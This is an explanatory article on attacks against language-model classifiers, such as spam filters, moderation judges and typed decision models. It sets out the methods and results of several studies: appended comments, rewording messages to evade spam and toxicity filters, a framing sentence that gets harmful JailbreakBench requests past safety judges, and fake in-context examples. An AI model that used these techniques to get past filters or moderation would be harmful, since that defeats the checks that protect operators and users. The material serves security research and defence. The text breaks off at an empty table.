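# Adversarial manipulation of language-model reasoning in classification tasks

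## How language models classify text by reasoning

Text classification means giving a piece of text one label from a fixed list: spam or legitimate, toxic or acceptable, correct or incorrect. For a long time, engineers built a separate statistical model for each task and trained it on thousands of labelled examples. Large language models, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, made much of that work optional. An operator can describe the task in a few sentences, paste in the text and ask for a label. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes it as ideal where labelled data is scarce. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they give the label. A reasoning classifier is a language model that reasons in this way and then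 gives one label from a fixed list.

Much of the text that such systems label comes from outsiders. Box, a company that manages business documents, uses an OpenAI service to classify those documents and route them to the next step, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Box tested the service on certificates of insurance, which an outside insurer or broker typically writes. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, give résumé screening and email filtering as applications, and Sultana and colleagues add social-network moderation, SMS spam filters and public comment sections, though neither team documents particular deployments. Job applicants, spammers and commenters write the text that the model reads, and they have an incentive to influence the label it assigns.

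### One email through a spam filter

A spam filter that uses a language model might receive an email that claims to come from a bank and asks the reader to confirm a password. The filter's operator has written a trusted instruction that defines spam and lists the two permitted labels, SPAM and HAM (legitimate mail). The email is untrusted input because a stranger wrote it. Liu and colleagues denote the instruction by $I$ and the input by $x$. Given both, the model writes some reasoning, $r$, for example that the sender's address does not belong to the bank and that the link leads to an unrelated site. It then gives the label, $y$, as SPAM, and the filter moves the email to the spam folder.

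Software first splits $I$ and $x$ into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and joins them into one sequence. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, the system selects one and adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats with the longer sequence. Each token of the reasoning therefore depends on the instruction, the email and the reasoning before it, and the label depends on the instruction, the email and all of the reasoning.

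A well-built web form sends the query and the customer's surname to the database separately, so a surname that contains a command never runs as one. A standard language model offers no such guarantee, because it receives the operator's sentences and the spammer's sentences in the same form and in one sequence, and has to learn any distinction between them. Liu and colleagues call this instruction-data ambiguity.

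Models can learn, to a fair degree, to ignore commands injected into the text they classify. Sultana and colleagues tried the same kind of injected command on Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, and on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The commands often worked on Llama and almost never on GPT-4o. The researchers credit OpenAI's training, which taught GPT-4o to rank the operator's instructions above the user's. But this learned preference applies only to commands. An email also contains claims, descriptions and arguments, and a spam filter can't be trained to disregard those because they are what it has to classify.

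### Two routes to the label

The dependence of each token on all earlier ones gives a compact formula for the label. The same email can lead the model to different reasoning on different runs, so the overall probability of a label is an average over every text $r$ that the model might write:

$$p(y \mid I, x) = \sum_r p(r \mid I, x)\; p(y \mid I, x, r)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes the reasoning $r$ after reading the instruction and the email. The second is the probability that it then gives the label $y$. A deployed filter usually writes only one $r$ per email, so the sum describes what would happen over many runs.

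The attacker's text is part of $x$, and $x$ appears in both factors, so the text can change the label in two ways. It can change the reasoning the model writes, which then leads to a different label, or it can leave the reasoning unchanged and change the label that follows it.

Text added to a message can change how often the model writes a particular piece of reasoning, or how it answers after writing it. Suppose, in a made-up example, that in 90% of runs the model writes $r_1$, which notes the false sender address, and then answers SPAM 98% of the time. In the other 10% it writes $r_2$, which mistakes the message for a routine account notice, and answers SPAM 10% of the time. The probability of SPAM is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.89. If the spammer adds a paragraph that only raises the frequency of $r_2$ to 80%, the probability of SPAM falls to 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.10, or about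 0.28. A different paragraph might leave $r_1$ at 90% but cut the chance of SPAM after it from 98% to 30%, which also lowers the overall probability to about 0.28.

The two attacks do equal damage but would look quite different in the logs. In the first, the written reasoning contains a bad step that a reviewer could find. In the second, the model correctly notes the false address but still lets the email through. A single paragraph can do some of both. The formula also holds for a model whose label hardly depends on its written reasoning. In that case, the second factor barely varies with $r$, so the first attack has little effect. Whether real models behave this way is an empirical question.

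Liu and colleagues give a reason to expect the first route to give attackers many opportunities. On questions such as whether an email is spam, language models often begin by writing down criteria for choosing between labels, even when they aren't asked to show their reasoning. Some criteria come from the instruction or common convention, and others are tentative rules of thumb. Once written, the criteria are part of the text the model reads, and the label depends on them as much as on the email. Text from an attacker that lists rules and then checks each one closely resembles the model's own reasoning.

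### Four designs

How much of this applies depends on how the classifier produces its label. In the simplest arrangement, direct labelling, the model reads the instruction and the text and answers with a word or two, which software maps to a label. Sultana and colleagues attack classifiers of this kind. Because there is no written $r$, the sum reduces to a single term, leaving only the direct route. Any weighing of evidence happens inside the network, where the operator cannot read it.

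A reasoning classifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. Operators often build one by prompting a general-purpose model to grade or classify text, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge. Many LLM judges explain their answers at some length. Kim and Qardahji (2026) observe in *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* that such a judge writes a paragraph to answer questions like whether an AI agent followed a policy, when the operator often needs only the answer and a measure of the judge's confidence.

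Purpose-built safety classifiers are models trained only to flag harmful or injected text. Experiments often use two of Meta's: Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, and Llama Prompt Guard 2, whose larger version has 86 million. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as outputting one label from a fixed taxonomy. The meanings of the labels are set during training, so the operator has less to specify but can't adjust as much.

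Typed decision models, the newest of the four, write no text and return only a probability, an option or a score. TypeSafe AI released the first well-known one, Jev, in September 2026. In the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), writes that ordinary language models generate one token at a time, each conditioned on the last, while Jev produces all its outputs in parallel. The developer defines the possible values of those outputs in advance. Almeida proposes using Jev for classifying, routing and scoring, and for detecting attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers the name "decision models" to TypeSafe's "System One models" and suggests spam detection as a natural use.

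A developer sends Jev a *state*, which is the text or structured data describing the case, together with one or more questions. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation, Jev evaluates each question separately against the same state. The questions come in three types, and Li and colleagues give the permitted ranges:

| Type | What the developer defines | What Jev returns | Example for an email |
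|---|---|---|---|
| Noul | A yes/no question | The probability of yes, from 0 to 1 | Does this message ask for a password? |
| Choice | 2 to 255 mutually exclusive options | The chosen option, a probability for every option, and a confidence | Phishing or legitimate? |
| Score | 2 to 10 ordered levels | A position on the scale, a probability for every level, and a confidence | How urgent is the tone? |

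"Noul" is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for yes/no outcomes, as Willison notes. The confidence for a Choice question is $(n \cdot p_{\max} - 1)/(n - 1)$, where $n$ is the number of options and $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability. It equals 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option takes everything. With two options and a top probability of 0.8, the confidence is 0.6. (Version 1.14 of Jev adds an experimental fourth type, which returns a bounding box in an image, as TypeSafe AI's *Jev* announcement explains. It plays no part in labelling text.)

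Jev's numbers become a label only when the operator's software applies a cutoff. TypeSafe publishes a recommended set of questions for screening messages to a chatbot, and Li and colleagues reproduce its thresholds. The software blocks a message when the probability of a hazard reaches 0.70 and sends it to human review at 0.35. A high enough severity score turns a review into a block. Lowering a harmful message's hazard probability from 0.75 to 0.34 is enough to get it past this policy, so an attacker doesn't have to make Jev rate the message as harmless.

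Almeida's claim that Jev cannot hallucinate is true only in that Jev cannot return an answer outside its predefined options. It can still choose the wrong option. Li and colleagues found that, with no attack present, Jev caught 62% of phishing emails, while three LLM judges from the GLM family of open models caught 77–81%. They report that TypeSafe acknowledges in its documentation that adversarial content in the state can influence Jev's answers, but gives no measurements. Jev has no written $r$ for an attacker to redirect, but $x$ still affects its answer.

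TypeSafe AI also advises developers to split up any question that would need extended reasoning or weighs several factors, and to combine the answers in code. For the bank email, this might mean asking about the sender, the link and the tone separately. Ordinary software would then weigh the answers, so the email's text could not change how they are weighed, though it could still manipulate the model's answer to each question.

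Other companies have followed quickly. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Srivastava, 2026) presents a Microsoft model that gives every permitted answer a probability in a single pass. The model is built on Qwen3.5-9B, an open Chinese model. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced general availability of a similar service on October 22. The service's answer types (a probability that a condition holds, a choice among options, a score on a rubric) match Jev's almost exactly.

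### What the attacker can write, know and want

Security researchers set out such assumptions in a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do and is trying to achieve. An attack's success rate means little without one. The studies by Sultana, Liu, Li and their colleagues all assume that the attacker cannot change the operator's instruction or the model's weights. The attacker can change only the untrusted input, and the studies differ in how much of it the attacker controls.

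Sultana and colleagues let the attacker rewrite the whole message as long as its meaning survives, as a spammer writing an email could. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker leaves the original text unchanged and adds a passage at the end. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) don't let the attacker change the case record. The attacker may only attach up to ten comments of at most 400 characters each, which the application labels as external. A support ticket works this way when people outside the company can reply to it. Li and colleagues also include attacks through web pages, documents and the results that software tools return to an AI agent. In those cases the attacker may never deal with the classifier's operator, and only leaves text where an agent will pick it up.

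Attackers' knowledge varies even more. At the low end, the attacker studied by Sultana and colleagues sees only the label returned for each attempt and may not know which model produced it. Li and colleagues assume the attacker also knows how the operator worded the question. They treat this as the realistic default for Jev because TypeSafe's recommended questions are public and many developers will presumably copy them. Liu and colleagues instead assume the attacker has labelled examples from the same task and a second language model that helps to write the attack.

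The best-informed attackers see the model's probabilities and can query it repeatedly. Wang and colleagues allow 100 queries per case. Probabilities reveal partial progress that labels don't. If a comment lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.7, the label stays the same, but an attacker who sees the probabilities knows to keep that comment and build on it. At Jev's listed price of $0.042 per million input tokens, a hundred queries of a thousand tokens each cost less than half a cent in total. An operator can hide the probabilities from outsiders, but anyone who can buy access to the same model can practice the attack in private.

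What an attacker has to do also depends on the type of task. Li and colleagues call a task rule-based when the label depends on whether the text matches something explicit, such as a listed hazard or an embedded instruction. Phishing detection is judgment-based because no single cue decides the label, and the classifier must weigh sender, links, urgency and tone together. An attacker has to hide or explain away the one deciding cue in a rule-based task, but in a judgment-based task it may be enough to change how the classifier weighs several cues against each other.

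Attackers' goals also vary. With two labels, each message has only one possible wrong label, so a spammer simply wants the classifier to answer HAM. With more labels, an attacker may want any wrong label or a specific one. Wang and colleagues count any wrong decision as a success for the attacker. Li and colleagues test separately for targeted misrouting, which is harder to achieve because the classifier has to choose the exact action the attacker picked. They also distinguish harmful messages that get through with low confidence from those that get through with high confidence. Many operators, including Box, send uncertain cases to a person, so only high-confidence errors are sure to escape notice. An attacker might also target the reviewers by pushing ordinary messages into their queue until they have no time for the dangerous ones.

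Most experiments reduce their results to an attack success rate, the share of decisions correct without the attack that become wrong under it. A 50% rate is a very different finding when the attacker rewrote the entire email than when the attacker added a short, labelled comment.

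## When a changed label counts as a successful attack

Suppose a filter reads 100 phishing emails and catches 80. An attacker adds a paragraph to each email, and the filter then catches 60. Accuracy has fallen by 20 percentage points, but that figure hides movement in both directions. The paragraph got 24 of the caught emails through, and it happened to make the filter catch 4 that it had missed. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only the damage, as a share of the 80 emails that the filter caught without the attack:

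$$\text{ASR} = \frac{24}{80} = 30\%$$

Leaving out the other 20 emails is reasonable, because an attack can't break a decision that was already wrong. But it means that each classifier's rate describes a different set of items. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) attacked several decision models on the same 100 multiple-choice knowledge questions. Before the attack, Jev had answered 83 correctly and Von, a small open model, only 18. The attack's 88.9% success rate against Von therefore represents only 16 of 18 questions, and comparing it with the 45.8% against Jev means little.

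The success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Across Xu and colleagues' seven datasets, a single sentence written to favour a wrong answer changed 16.9% of Jev's correct answers, while a search of up to 64 attempts per item changed 61.4%. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran twelve kinds of attack on Jev in *JevAdvBench*, and 46.3% of the attacks on correctly answered questions succeeded. But at least one of the twelve succeeded on 91.5% of the questions, and this figure matters more to an operator who expects a determined attacker.

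### Labels that change without an attack

Some labels change even when the input stays the same. Li and colleagues sent each of their clean moderation and phishing cases to the classifiers two more times. Jev's resulting action (pass, review, block or referral to support) changed in 1.0% of the moderation comparisons and in none of the phishing ones. The five LLM judges changed theirs in 4.8–8.6% of the moderation comparisons and 1.5–5.2% of the phishing ones. A 5% attack success rate against Jev would therefore be mostly due to the attack, but the same rate would not be evidence that the attack affected a judge that changes 8% of its decisions anyway.

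Subtracting the full 8% repeat-query rate from the moderation success rate would overcorrect. The repeat-query rate covers changes in every direction, on both harmless and harmful messages, whereas the moderation success rate covers only harmful messages that the judge had flagged and then passed. Li and colleagues use the repeat-query rate as a threshold that an attack has to exceed. A tester could get a more suitable number to subtract by resending the flagged harmful messages unchanged and counting how many pass.

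The more queries a search makes, the more likely it is that a random error will be counted as a successful attack. If every query carried an independent 1% chance of a random error, 64 queries would produce at least one error 47% of the time. Real errors cluster on borderline cases, so the true inflation is smaller, but a careful tester still sends the winning text again. Hu and colleagues send it three times and require two wrong answers. On clean questions, 4 of Jev's 2,388 answers (0.17%) were wrong, so random error can't explain much of their 46.3% attack success rate. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the label changes at any point in the search. Even so, on 229 of the 508 items they attacked, Jev gave the wrong option a probability of at least 0.7, which is hard to explain as random variation on a borderline case.

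### From the same meaning to the same answer

A label can also change because the attacker changed the case being classified. Early work on adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose to fool a model) often dealt with images, where the altered picture could look identical to the original. Two different sentences never look identical, so researchers instead asked that an altered sentence keep its meaning, which normally keeps the correct label the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an exception. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a passage's meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English.

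Many published attacks failed the requirement. Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler, which swaps words for supposed synonyms until the classifier errs. One of its edits changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one, so it was reasonable for the label to switch from positive to negative. When they tightened the similarity limits to match human judgements and added a grammar check, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. For the benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), five people checked each altered example, and filtering removed around 90% of the candidates from most attacks. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), manual scoring found that only 11% of the adversarial examples kept their meaning, far fewer than automatic scores had suggested.

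Appended text fits the requirement badly because it nearly always adds to the message's meaning, even though every original word stays in place. Suppose the record on a refund ticket states that the order arrived broken, so the right decision is to refund. Someone then adds that the customer has already received a replacement. If that's true, the right decision may now be to refuse, in which case a model is right to switch. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) had made the same point about edits that negate a phrase, noting that the model could be entirely right to change its output.

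Almost any sentence added to a text changes its overall meaning, so researchers require only that the addition leave the correct label unchanged. They disagree about how to check this.

### New facts and decisive facts

In Xu and colleagues' attack, whether a changed label counts as a success depends heavily on the check that the original answer is still correct. For each item, they set the most probable wrong answer as the target. A language model, Gemma 4 12B, writes background sentences that make the target more plausible, and software inserts them into the record without marking them as additions. The sentences may contain new facts about the case as long as the original answer remains the only correct one. A separate call to the same model enforces that condition. The search then builds on the sentences that shift the probabilities furthest toward the target.

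Wang and colleagues reran the official code on 221 items that Jev had answered correctly and got 125 successes, or 56.6%. They then had gpt-6.1-sol, a model that had played no part in the search, compare the added sentences with the record. It found new facts in 99 of the 125. It also checked for contradictions, commands, changes to the question and claims of authority, and only 24 successes had none of these problems. Wang and colleagues call this share, 24 of 221 or 10.9%, the effective success rate.

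| Benchmark | Items Jev answered correctly | Answers changed | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 93 | 25 | 10 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries and other narrative puzzles) | 67 | 40 | 2 |
| SST-5 (rating film reviews) | 61 | 60 | 12 |
| All | 221 | 125 | 24 |

The collapse on MuSR isn't surprising. A short mystery gives a writer plenty of room to invent a motive or a sighting.

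The 10.9% is the share of items on which Jev changed its answer without any new fact. It may leave out items on which Jev was wrong to change its answer, because a new fact need not be decisive. For example, if the butler's fingerprints are on the knife, learning that the gardener owned a similar knife shouldn't clear the butler.

Xu and colleagues' human check supports this reading. Three annotators, who didn't know the target answer or whether the attack had worked, reviewed 250 successful additions from four decision models. By majority vote, they judged that 229 (91.6%) were natural, left the original answer as the only correct one and added no decisive evidence. The annotators agreed well, with κ between 0.72 and 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

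Wang and colleagues were less successful with a similar question. Two annotators audited 90 successes from three attacks, 30 of them from a rerun of Xu and colleagues' method. They agreed about which additions contained new facts (κ = 0.78), and both found a new fact in 17 of those 30. They barely agreed on whether the added text changed the correct decision (κ = 0.08, rising only to 0.14 after clearer instructions). κ can be low when nearly every item gets the same answer, so the real disagreement may be milder. Still, this result is a fair reason to prefer a test for new facts, which people seem able to apply consistently, even though it discards some attacks in which Jev did err.

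These checks also exclude attacks that succeed by lying. They assume the added sentences are true, but an attacker who writes that the customer already has a replacement may well have made it up. In that case the correct decision is still to give the refund, and the customer loses it because of an invented fact. Wang and colleagues answer that a careful operator can remove such claims or verify them against trusted sources. Where the operator can't do this and the attacker can write into the record, the raw 56.6% is a better guide to the risk than 10.9%.

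Researchers who agree on a check can still count the attacks it rejects differently. Hu and colleagues used language models to review whether the correct answer had survived in most of their 7,802 candidate attacks, and kept 5,586. The success rate was 55.1% before the review. It is 46.3% if the rejected attacks are excluded entirely, and 32.3% if they are counted as failures. Wang and colleagues' 10.9% counts rejected attacks as failures. Removing their 101 rejected successes from the denominator as well would give 24 of 120, or 20%. The reliability of Hu and colleagues' review is also doubtful, because its verdicts agreed only weakly with another model's labels on a sample of about 50 cases (κ between 0.14 and 0.41).

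### An argument that skips the new label

Wang and colleagues want to show that a changed decision is wrong without having to judge the new answer. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The correct decision, $D^*$, depends only on the rule $R$ that the question sets and the facts $F$ of the case, so $D^* = R(F)$.
2. Only an authorised source, such as the original record or a designated reviewer, may change the facts. Outsiders may not change the question.
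3. The added comments come from outsiders and state no new fact, so $R$, $F$ and $D^*$ all stay as they were.
4. The model's decision was correct before the comments arrived.
5. Any change the comments cause is therefore a change to a wrong decision.

Under one definition, a label change is legitimate if someone can attribute it to an authorised change of facts, and any other label change is manipulation. This approach saves a great deal of labelling. The reasoning behind it is valid, but the premises are less certain.

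Under the premise about authorised sources, a true comment can count as manipulation if the commenter lacks permission to influence the decision. Suppose an outsider correctly comments that a missing parcel has turned up. A model that closes the ticket in response has made the right decision, but by this definition it has been manipulated. Wang and colleagues accept this consequence. Their proposed defence holds back comments that point out a genuine error along with all the others, and they recommend routing such comments through an authorised reviewer. This is a sensible way to run a ticket system, but the definition still counts some corrections as manipulation. Their measured success rates exclude such corrections because the attacks start only from decisions that Jev got right.

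The premise also assumes that somebody trustworthy wrote the record. A spam filter has no such record, since a stranger wrote the entire email.

Wang and colleagues count a claim in a comment as new if it concerns the particular case and the record neither states nor strictly entails it. General knowledge is allowed, so a comment could falsely assert that banks routinely ask for passwords by email and still count as adding no new facts. The argument holds despite this, because the correct decision doesn't change, but a comment that adds no new facts by this definition may contain false claims.

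In practice, a decision counts as "correct before the comments arrived" if it matched the benchmark's label. In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, 586 of the 862 labels are Jev's own stable answers from ten repeated runs. Three language-model agents, working blind, agreed with 98.8% of the labels that originally came from Jev, which supports those labels unless the agents share Jev's mistakes. Where they do, the label is wrong, and an attack that corrects Jev's answer would count as a success.

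A changed label is hardest to judge when the question is vague. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a sarcastic film review says that the film is "best enjoyed by frat boys", and two outside comments describe this as praise. Jev's rating rises from 0.50 to 2.01 on a scale from 0 to 4, or from negative to neutral. The original 0.50 was already exactly on the boundary between two levels. If the scale doesn't specify how to rate a backhanded compliment, $R(F)$ has no single value, and the change doesn't show that the new rating is wrong.

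Wang and colleagues concede that a question rarely specifies how its criterion applies to every case, and that a comment can change the label by favoring one reading. They treat this as a framing effect, in which a new description of the same problem changes the choice, and hold that a rational decision-maker would resist it. A model that switches from one defensible reading to another because a stranger suggested it is inconsistent, and its operator has good reason to object. But the new label isn't necessarily incorrect, since it may be as defensible as the old one.

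They also note that sceptical readers can set aside the comments that reinterpret the criterion. On a subset of 58 items, their attack changed 15 decisions without such comments and 20 with them, so vagueness in the criterion doesn't explain all the changes. Still, their argument is strongest for questions with a definite answer, while by their own account the attack works best on questions that leave the most unspecified.

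### Asking only why someone might do it

In moderation, the judge classifies the message itself, and the sender can change what they ask for in it. Li and colleagues put one sentence in front of each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The added sentence is only a request for a general explanation of why someone might attempt such a thing, for a training slide about warning signs. The harmful request follows word for word.

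GPT-6 Astra had flagged 79 of the plain requests, and it passed 56% of those after the sentence was added. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 54%. Jev had also flagged 79 and passed 7, or 9%. Another 12 moved from block to the less severe review label, but the success rate doesn't count these. Sampling error and repeat-query noise are far too small to explain the gap between Jev and the GPT judges.

Jev ranks well ahead on robustness here, but Li and colleagues warn that letting the message pass is not necessarily a mistake. One of the operator's questions is how much harm could result if the assistant complied with the message. Complying with the new message means explaining motives, which does little harm. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have answered correctly, and Jev, which appears to rate the harmful request in the message, may have raised a false alarm. Jev raises false alarms more often than the LLM judges,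 flagging 27% of benign requests compared with their 9–17%. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the message's author changed the facts of the case and was entitled to do so.

However, the message still contains the full original request, and a chatbot might answer it. Passing the message is an error only if the chatbot then explains the method as well as the motives. Li and colleagues didn't measure this, but running a chatbot on the passed messages and grading its replies would largely settle the question.

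They did test which part of the sentence has the effect, in a 2×2 experiment that crosses the teaching purpose with the request for an explanation. The fourth condition is the plain request, for which the rate is zero by construction. The others gave these success rates:

| Added sentence | Jev | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching purpose only | 0% | 6% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
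| Explanation request only | 0% | 56% | 57% | 53% | 55% | 32% |
| Both | 9% | 56% | 54% | 26% | 26% | 15% |

For the LLM judges, the explanation request accounts for the whole effect. Other added sentences, which asked for a high-level outline or called the request a thought experiment, got at most 8% of messages through any system. This pattern is consistent with the judges rating the answer that a message asks for, since an account of motives is harmless but an outline of the steps isn't. That supports the view that many of the passes were correct. Li and colleagues haven't tested this idea with a version that asks in general terms *how* someone might do it.

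The teaching-purpose row is weaker evidence than it looks because Li and colleagues removed the explanation request by replacing it with its opposite, a demand to show the request in full detail. That demand could easily have cancelled any benefit from the teaching purpose. On the GLM judges, adding the purpose to the explanation request roughly halved the success rate, perhaps because calling something training material about warning signs marks the topic as harmful.

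The attack succeeded against Jev only when the sentence contained both parts. The explanation request alone lowered Jev's average severity score from 2.53 to 2.23, while the LLM judges' scores fell by 1.20 to 1.41 points. Jev's average was still above the policy's severity cutoff of 2.0, but only by 0.23, and Li and colleagues caution that a slightly stronger sentence would remove that margin.

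## Rewording the input and planting misleading examples

An attacker can make a classifier choose the wrong label without giving it a command or telling it how to decide. A spammer can reword a message to remove the usual signs of spam. If the operator's prompt teaches the task with labelled examples, the attacker can also write text that looks like another example.

### From single words to whole messages

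Attacks on older classifiers mostly changed a word or a letter at a time. TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK replace the words that most affect the classifier's output, while TextBugger and DeepWordBug put typos into them. These programs find those words by repeatedly querying the classifier, usually with access to its probabilities.

Large language models are much harder to fool this way. In *ICL-Evader*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker couldn't query the real classifier, so they prepared the edits on a stand-in model and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The most effective edits lowered detection by only 8–12 percentage points, depending on the task. Using a stand-in probably explains part of the small effect, because edits that exploit one model's sensitivities may not work on another.

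Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, had the victim model do the rewording. Their method, PromptAttack, shows the model a text with its correct label and asks for a version that keeps the meaning but would receive a different label. Each request includes one of nine editing instructions, such as adding typos, swapping up to two words for synonyms, appending a meaningless user handle or changing the syntax. A filter discards versions that stray too far from the original. On GPT-3.5, the strongest form of the attack, which tries all nine instructions and keeps any version that works, changed 48% of correct answers across a set of standard language tasks. No single instruction changed more than 17%, and synonym swaps changed only 7%.

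When Sultana and colleagues ran PromptAttack on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B with the filters off, its success rate never exceeded 1.2%. This is probably partly because the models were newer, but the texts were also different. Sultana and colleagues deliberately chose clear cases, such as comments from a "severe toxic" category. By contrast, one review that GPT-3.5 got wrong calls a film corny and predictable but somehow heartwarming, which is ambiguous enough that a stray handle at the end changed the model's answer.

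Their own attack, Dynamic Deceptor, rewrites the whole message and tailors the changes to it. A single language model plays all the attacker's parts, with a different prompt for each:

1. The target classifier labels the original message.
2. The attacker's model explains why someone might call the message spam, for example because it makes a free offer with a deadline.
3. A second prompt turns that explanation into instructions for rewording this particular message.
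4. A third prompt carries out the instructions.
5. A fourth scores how similar the new message is to the old one, from 1 to 10. With GPT-4o, a rewrite needs at least 7.
6. If the target still answers SPAM, or the similarity is too low, the attacker revises the explanation and instructions and tries again, for up to eight rounds.

The explanation in step 2 is the attacker's guess at the target's criteria, because the target writes no reasoning to copy. The guess seems to be good, since rewrites that fooled GPT-4o also fooled other, specialised classifiers 68–100% of the time, even though those classifiers were not used in the search.

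A cheaper version, Static Deceptor, skips the explanation and the tailored instructions and only tells the model whether its last attempt worked. It cost 1.5 cents per message on GPT-4o, versus 7 cents for the full method. The success rates below cover two sets of spam, one of hateful or offensive tweets, one of toxic comments, and one of political statements that fact-checkers rated blatantly false. The spam detection set has 300 items and the others have 100 each.

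| Texts | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | Llama-3-70B, dynamic | Llama-3-70B, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 52% | 25% | 64% | 74% |
| Spam detection | 47% | 44% | 61% | 75% |
| Hateful tweets | 97% | 92% | 99% | 90% |
| Toxic comments | 75% | 75% | 86% | 60% |
| False statements | 65% | 63% | 100% | 100% |

The highest numbers are the least alarming. In the examples that Sultana and colleagues print for hateful and toxic text, the tailored instructions tell the model to remove the offensive language. One tweet used a slur for a woman while rating her out of ten, and the rewrite keeps the rating but calls her "this person". A classifier that stops flagging the tweet may well be right, and a troll who has to drop the slurs has lost much of what they wanted to post. Among the false statements, a claim that a congressman was *responsible* for a government loan guarantee became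 a claim that he *supported* it, which is a different claim and needs its own fact-check. These rewrites passed the similarity check, but they arguably fail the requirement that the correct label stay the same. (The same softening is a problem for purification, a defence in which a model rewords each input before classification.)

The spam results are more worrying because a spammer doesn't care about the wording as long as people respond. In one example, a blunt message telling the reader to call a number at once became a courteous notice about changes to a billing process, with the same number at the end, so it still served the spammer's purpose. Many of the other rewrites, however, replaced suspicious links and phone numbers with placeholders. Sultana and colleagues point out that a spammer could put the real details back, but they don't report testing whether the classifier would then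 catch the message. Their static results on Llama are also too high, since many of the successful rewrites kept only fragments of the original and Llama still scored them as similar.

An attacker can succeed without knowing which model is in use. When GPT-4o wrote the attacks and Llama was the target, 48–53% of the spam got through, a similar share to when GPT-4o was also the target. Sultana and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on how capable the attacker's model is. A spammer could see the target's labels by sending test messages to an account protected by the same filter.

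### Maths problems disguised as code

Rewording can also change what kind of text an input appears to be without changing its substance. Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, studied classifiers that sort requests into mathematics, code and general text so that a service can send each one to a suitable model. They had GPT-4o rewrite 500 maths problems to look like coding tasks, at three levels. The easy level changes the vocabulary, the medium level also changes the structure, and the hard level changes the genre, so the problem reads like a bug report. They intended people to still recognise the problems as maths at all three levels.

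| Classifier | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, labelling directly | 98% | 98% | 64% |
| GPT-5-Nano, labelling directly | 93% | 64% | 34% |
| Network trained on Qwen3-32B's features | 12% | 0.4% | 0% |
| NormStat, using Qwen3-32B's features | 92% | 81% | 0% |

These are accuracies, so lower numbers mean a more effective disguise. When labelling directly, two Qwen models got 96–100% of the undisguised problems right, and the GPT-5 models would presumably have done about as well.

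The trained network receives Qwen3-32B's internal features for a problem, averaged over its tokens, and has learned a boundary between maths and code. Each coding term in a disguised algebra or geometry problem pulls that average towards the code side. The same network scored 87% on undisguised problems. NormStat has no trained boundary. It compares the overall size of the features, and how much that size varies from token to token, with reference values for each class. Coding vocabulary affects those quantities much less.

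Chen and colleagues offer this explanation for trained classifiers, but it can't fully explain GPT-5's results, because coding words and code-like structure barely affected that model. Only the change of genre lowered its accuracy much, so GPT-5 may rely on a broader cue about what sort of document it is reading. Some of its errors may also be defensible. Chen and colleagues' prompt for direct labelling defines maths as text whose main focus is mathematics, and a maths problem written up as a software bug is arguably a borderline case. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

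This attack needs very little access. GPT-4o worked from one fixed prompt per level, with no round-by-round feedback from the target.

### Text that poses as an example

Many operators teach a language model its task by putting labelled examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A typical prompt begins with the instruction, followed by examples that each consist of a marker, a text, a second marker and the correct label. The new message comes last, with the second marker and a blank for the label after it. The model fills in the blank by continuing the pattern.

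He and colleagues attacked classifiers of this kind with 32 examples in the prompt. The attacker can change only the message, never queries the classifier, and doesn't know the operator's exact template. The classifiers write no reasoning, and the label with the highest probability wins. The researchers tried three attacks:

- **Fake claim.** The attacker adds a sentence asserting that the text is harmless, and sometimes repeats it. The claim works better at the end of the message than at the beginning. At the end, a plain assertion also beat both a hesitant one and an emphatic one, perhaps because emphasis looks like manipulation.
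- **Template.** The attacker formats the harmful message as a completed example, with a label already attached, and then adds a harmless text. The model fills in the label for the harmless text. One fake example was enough, whereas many-shot attacks plant dozens or hundreds.
- **Needle in a haystack.** The attacker buries the harmful message among harmless ones. Formatting codes can hide the padding from human readers, who then see only the harmful part. Sixteen harmless texts worked about as well as any larger number.

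He and colleagues report a headline success rate of 95.3%, which is the fall in detection from 95.3% to zero. The table shows the relative fall instead, which is closer to the usual attack success rate, although it subtracts any items that the attack happened to correct. Each cell gives the result for Llama 3.1 8B, then for DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model from 2025.

| Attack | Toxic comments | Illicit advertising | Negative film reviews |
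|---|---|---|---|
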